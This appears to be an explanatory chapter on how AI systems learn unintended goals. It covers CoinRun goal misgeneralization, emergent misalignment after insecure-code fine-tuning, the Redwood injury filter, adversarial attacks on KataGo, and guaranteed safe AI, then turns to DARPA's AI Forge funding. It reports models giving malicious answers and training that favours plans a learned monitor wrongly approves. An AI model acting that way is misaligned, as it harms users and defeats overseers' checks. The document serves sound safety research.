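The delivery robot imagined earlier could walk easily to the wrong room in a new building. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

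The designers had specified the reward correctly, since the points were for getting the coin. But in training, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, and the network learned the unintended goal of going right.

"Go right" was a guess at the agent's goal, because the agent might have been looking for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable to check this, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be too simple to assume that a network has one goal.

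Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. These remedies are easy to apply when the designer already knows which two goals the network might confuse, but nobody can list all the goals that a language model trained on much of the internet might confuse.

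Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Let τ be a record of what a system does. They ask how probable τ would be for an agent pursuing some goal,

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R,

where η(R) is the weight given to each R in advance. They compare this with the probability of τ for a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal. If the system earns little reward in the new setting but its behavior is more probable for an agent, it has misgeneralized its goal. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and about 0.07 for one that wandered at random after being moved. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and someone has to choose the weights.

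### Why certificates miss the difference

A simplified CoinRun illustrates why a robustness certificate doesn't show which goal a network has learned. Suppose a network takes two numbers as input, c for the direction of the coin and e for the direction of the level's end, each +1 for right and −1 for left. Some training levels are mirrored, but the coin is always at the end, so the only training inputs (c, e) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

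A coin-seeker follows the sign of c, and an end-seeker follows the sign of e. Both are perfectly accurate in training, and both have a certified radius of 1, because c or e must change by that much to reach zero, where the answer flips. A tester with all the certificates for the training inputs could not tell the two networks apart.

They differ on the input (−1, 1), where the coin is to the left and the end is to the right. That point is at distance 2 from both training inputs, outside the certified region around each. The end-seeker's mistake there also has a certified radius of 1, so the tester could prove that the end-seeker reliably goes the wrong way.

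Requiring larger certificates does not solve the problem. The network with the largest possible radius on both training inputs follows the sign of c + e, which gives a radius of √2, or about 1.41. When the coin and the end are in opposite directions, c + e is zero and the network favors neither direction. Training for robustness can therefore change which goal a network learns, but it does not particularly favor the intended one.

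### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Language models can also learn something much broader than their trainers meant to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for help with code, in which the assistant gave the user code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20 percent of responses, and about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1.

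In one control, the users said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same flaws, but the broad misconduct did not appear. What the model learned therefore depended on both the code and the apparent intent behind it.

The basic effect appears in several models and with training data other than code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in four model families. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then separated the activity inside GPT-4o into 2.1 million features and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o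 misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to behave on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result for the network layer that worked best. Both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger, but the original models showed almost no such pattern.

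Converting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model had learned a goal of harming people, because such a goal should not depend so much on format. Malicious answers to single questions also differ from the steady pursuit of a goal over many steps, which CoinRun did show.

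### The case for typical-case science

When two goals fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on the solutions that training tends to find. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on these tendencies, since nearly every real task is varied enough to teach general skills and has substitutes for the intended goal. They expect networks to learn substitutes that are simpler or that supply feedback more often. Typical-case theory is meant to explain such tendencies, and someone who thinks alignment lacked this science can point out that nobody had a theory good enough to predict the results above.

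Emergent misalignment is a good example. Li and colleagues say that its discoverers found it by accident. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a pre-publication survey in which experts found the result highly unexpected. If a few thousand examples of bad code can change how a model treats people, developers need to be able to predict what other training will do.

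One candidate for such a theory is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behavior, and the theory measures how much of the space of possible settings each solution takes up.

Suppose one model has a loss of a² + b² and another has a loss of a²b², where the parameters a and b lie between −1 and 1. The first model's loss is zero only when both parameters are zero, while the second's is zero when either one is. The area of parameter space where the loss is below one in a million is about 0.000003 for the first model and 0.032 for the second, which is 10,000 times as large. The area where the loss is below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, with λ equal to 1 for the first model and ½ for the second. Watanabe's theory calls λ the learning coefficient.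 A low λ means that many changes to a solution's parameters barely affect the loss, and in this sense the solution is simple.

Now suppose a learner weighs all parameter settings by Bayes' rule. After n examples, it prefers the solution for which

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

is smallest, apart from smaller terms. If going right and getting the coin fit the training levels equally well, only λ matters. A difference of 1 in λ gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 after 100,000 examples, so more data of the same kind makes the learner surer of the simpler goal, even if it is the wrong one.

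Scattering some coins changes this. Suppose seeking the coin then has an average loss 0.01 lower than going right, but a learning coefficient 50 higher. The learner goes right until it has seen about 55,000 examples, then switches to seeking the coin. These numbers are invented, but if a theory could supply real ones, a designer could calculate how much varied data a task needs.

Researchers have begun to measure the coefficient in real networks. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues estimated it repeatedly while training a small language model of about 3 million parameters. The estimates divided training into stages that matched changes in the model's abilities. The model first learned which words tend to follow one another, then common longer phrases, and later built a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. Someone watching only the falling loss could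 easily have missed some of these changes.

If researchers could detect a goal forming in the same way, they might be able to stop training before it became established. Nobody has shown this for a goal in a large model. Gradient descent is also not a Bayesian learner, and the link between the two is still uncertain. But there are hints that misalignment depends on which solutions training tends to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in search of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Training may find broad misconduct more easily than a habit confined to one task. Tests of small perturbations would not have raised this question about typical training.

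### The case for the worst case

Even if theorists had succeeded, and a developer could show that a model nearly always learns the intended goal, that might not be good enough. A model that takes 10 million actions a day and does something disastrous in one of every million does so ten times a day, even though its average conduct would look excellent. A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. The trials also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to cause harm.

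In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to reach this kind of reliability. Its researchers had one language model continue fan fiction and trained a second to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors, some using a tool that helped them alter the text, looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers trained the filter on those examples.

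Before this adversarial training, the filter already cut the share of continuations with an injury on ordinary stories from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, near the limit of what the researchers could measure. But a contractor needed only 20 minutes to find a failure unaided, and 13 with the tool. Adversarial training raised these times to 44 and 26 minutes without making the filter worse on ordinary stories.

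The training helped, but a contractor with the tool could still expect to find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. The researchers had hoped for a filter with no failures that anyone could find, and later said they had fallen well short. For the worst-case side, this is an argument for more research, because a system that was almost perfect on average was easy to defeat, and the measurements on ordinary stories did not reveal this weakness.

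Learned overseers make the problem worse. People can't check everything a capable model does, so many alignment proposals have other models do the checking. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. That is an excellent error rate for plans that arrive at random, but a system that generates 30,000 independent variations on a harmful plan has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards approval will favor harmful plans that the monitor wrongly approves.

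KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, shows how large the gap can be. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and later versions won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent did not play Go well, and amateurs could beat an early version of it. A training process that used KataGo as its judge would have rewarded terrible play. FAR.AI uses this kind of evidence to argue that alignment proposals depend on robustness.

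Worst-case methods can help with learned goals if the worst case is taken over whole situations instead of small changes to an input. Suppose a coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, and an agent that always runs right gets every coin in ordinary levels but only a fifth of the coins in levels with random placement. If random placement occurs in 2 percent of training levels, this agent averages 9.84 points and a perfect coin-seeker averages 10, so training on average reward does little to correct the agent. But on a level where the agent misses the coin, its regret (the reward it could have had but didn't get) is the full 10 points.

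In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can come close to the best average reward and still produce the wrong goal, but that this cannot happen when training comes close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In their experiments on small grid worlds, existing methods based on regret did better than ordinary training, though they did not always find the right policy. The method needs levels in which the intended and wrong goals call for different behavior, so somebody still has to ensure that such levels can occur in training. Even so, Wald's minimax reasoning is useful for the problem that worst-case theorists supposedly neglected.

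Typical-case science and worst-case methods are compatible, since the science would help developers predict what a model learns and the methods limit the damage when a prediction is wrong. CoinRun and emergent misalignment are good evidence that developers lacked the knowledge to make these predictions, but they don't show that robustness research kept that knowledge from developing.

### Proofs about the world

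The most ambitious worst-case proposal tries to make learned goals matter less. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described an approach that they called guaranteed safe AI. One of the co-authors was Christian Szegedy, who had led the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks. The approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
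- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

A proof of this kind would concern the consequences of an action rather than small changes to an input. Before sending a command, for example, a power-grid controller might have to show that the command cannot overload a line. This check would work whether the controller's network had learned the goal of keeping the power on or some other goal.

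The guarantee is only as good as the world model. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(the world model is wrong) + P(harm, if the world model is right).

If a proof limits the last term to one in a million but there is a 5 percent chance that the model omits something important, the overall bound is still just over 5 percent. Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in 2024, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that, for many feared AI threats, nobody has models or measurements good enough to apply a proof to the physical world. A capable system with a bad goal would also have a reason to look for gaps in the model, which brings back the problem of optimization against an overseer.

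Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They described a range of world models and verifiers, from weak to strong. A world model can include several rival hypotheses and allow only actions that are safe under all of them. That reply works best in a limited domain such as a power grid. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because no one knows how to write down every effect on people that should count as harm.

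So far, people have mostly built tools. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British civilian body modeled partly on DARPA, set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple. In 2025 a group that included Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, tested language models on 12,504 tasks that required writing code and proving that it met a formal specification. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, a programming language made for such proofs, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians use. Those rates suggest that writing the proofs may soon be the easy part, but they give little indication of who will write the specifications.

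DARPA has shown a similar interest through CLARA, a program that seeks to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that proofs can verify a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA fits the idea that military funders want proofs, but it came after the civilian proposal and has no evident connection to learned goals.

### Who paid to study learned goals?

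No American defense agency appears among the funders of the CoinRun study. Langosco and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Camp, which brought most of them together. One of the researchers also had support from the Long Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation. DeepMind and OpenAI employed the people who extended the work on goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of Redwood, so it paid for research on both learned goals and worst-case reliability.

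The CoinRun experiment wasn't run until 2021, though the game was available by 2019 and people had discussed the underlying worry online since at least 2016. A shortage of money for computing can't explain the delay, because each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, which would have cost roughly $100 to rent. Langosco and colleagues say that no academic work had focused on the worry before. The idea had developed outside universities, among people most learning theorists didn't read, and this seems a likelier cause of the delay than military grants for robustness.

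Some robustness researchers later studied the goals that networks learn. Aleksander Madry's co-author Makelov helped write OpenAI's paper on the toxic persona, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who had posted an early robustness guarantee in 2017, worked on searching for better-behaved training outcomes. Their robustness work evidently didn't keep them from the subject permanently, though it might have delayed them.

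The Navy's 2020 call on deep learning had already included questions about learned goals, without using the term. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, addresses them much more directly. It covers interpretability and control as well as adversarial robustness. The NSF says interpretability aims to make the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The control research is meant to provide evidence that a model's behavior stays within bounds.

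Two of the 15 challenges in DARPA's June 2026 guide mention learned goals. In one, DARPA asks universities to make models easier to steer "at the base layer", through better fine-tuning or changes to internal representations, and to test whether a model keeps to its operator's intent. In the other, it treats an agent's goals as a possible reason not to trust the agent and asks for secure containment. In a third challenge, on interpretability, DARPA suggests tracing odd behavior back to a particular part of the training process, which is close to what a science of learned goals would involve. That challenge also mentions "goal formation", but DARPA uses the term for goals an agent sets itself while working on a task.

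DARPA defines goal misgeneralization as a failure of capability, but in CoinRun the agent kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal. A university team could therefore satisfy DARPA's wording by making a model's skills more reliable, without learning anything about its goals.

The guide's requests cover both typical and worst cases, including tests that predict how an agent will perform in practice and estimates of "rare but catastrophic failures instead of just average-case performance". The requests have partly civilian origins. The White House had already called for a program on the same three subjects in its AI Action Plan, and DARPA consulted AI companies as well as defense and intelligence officials about the challenges.

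It is too early to say what AI Forge will fund. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A newer list of nine challenges from GovSignals adds AI assurance as a fourth area. None of its headings mentions learned goals, though one is about how to verify that agents remain steerable when their objectives change.

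An October Department of War release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists $40 million for AI Forge. At the announced project budgets, that would pay for between 13 and 53 projects across all the areas.
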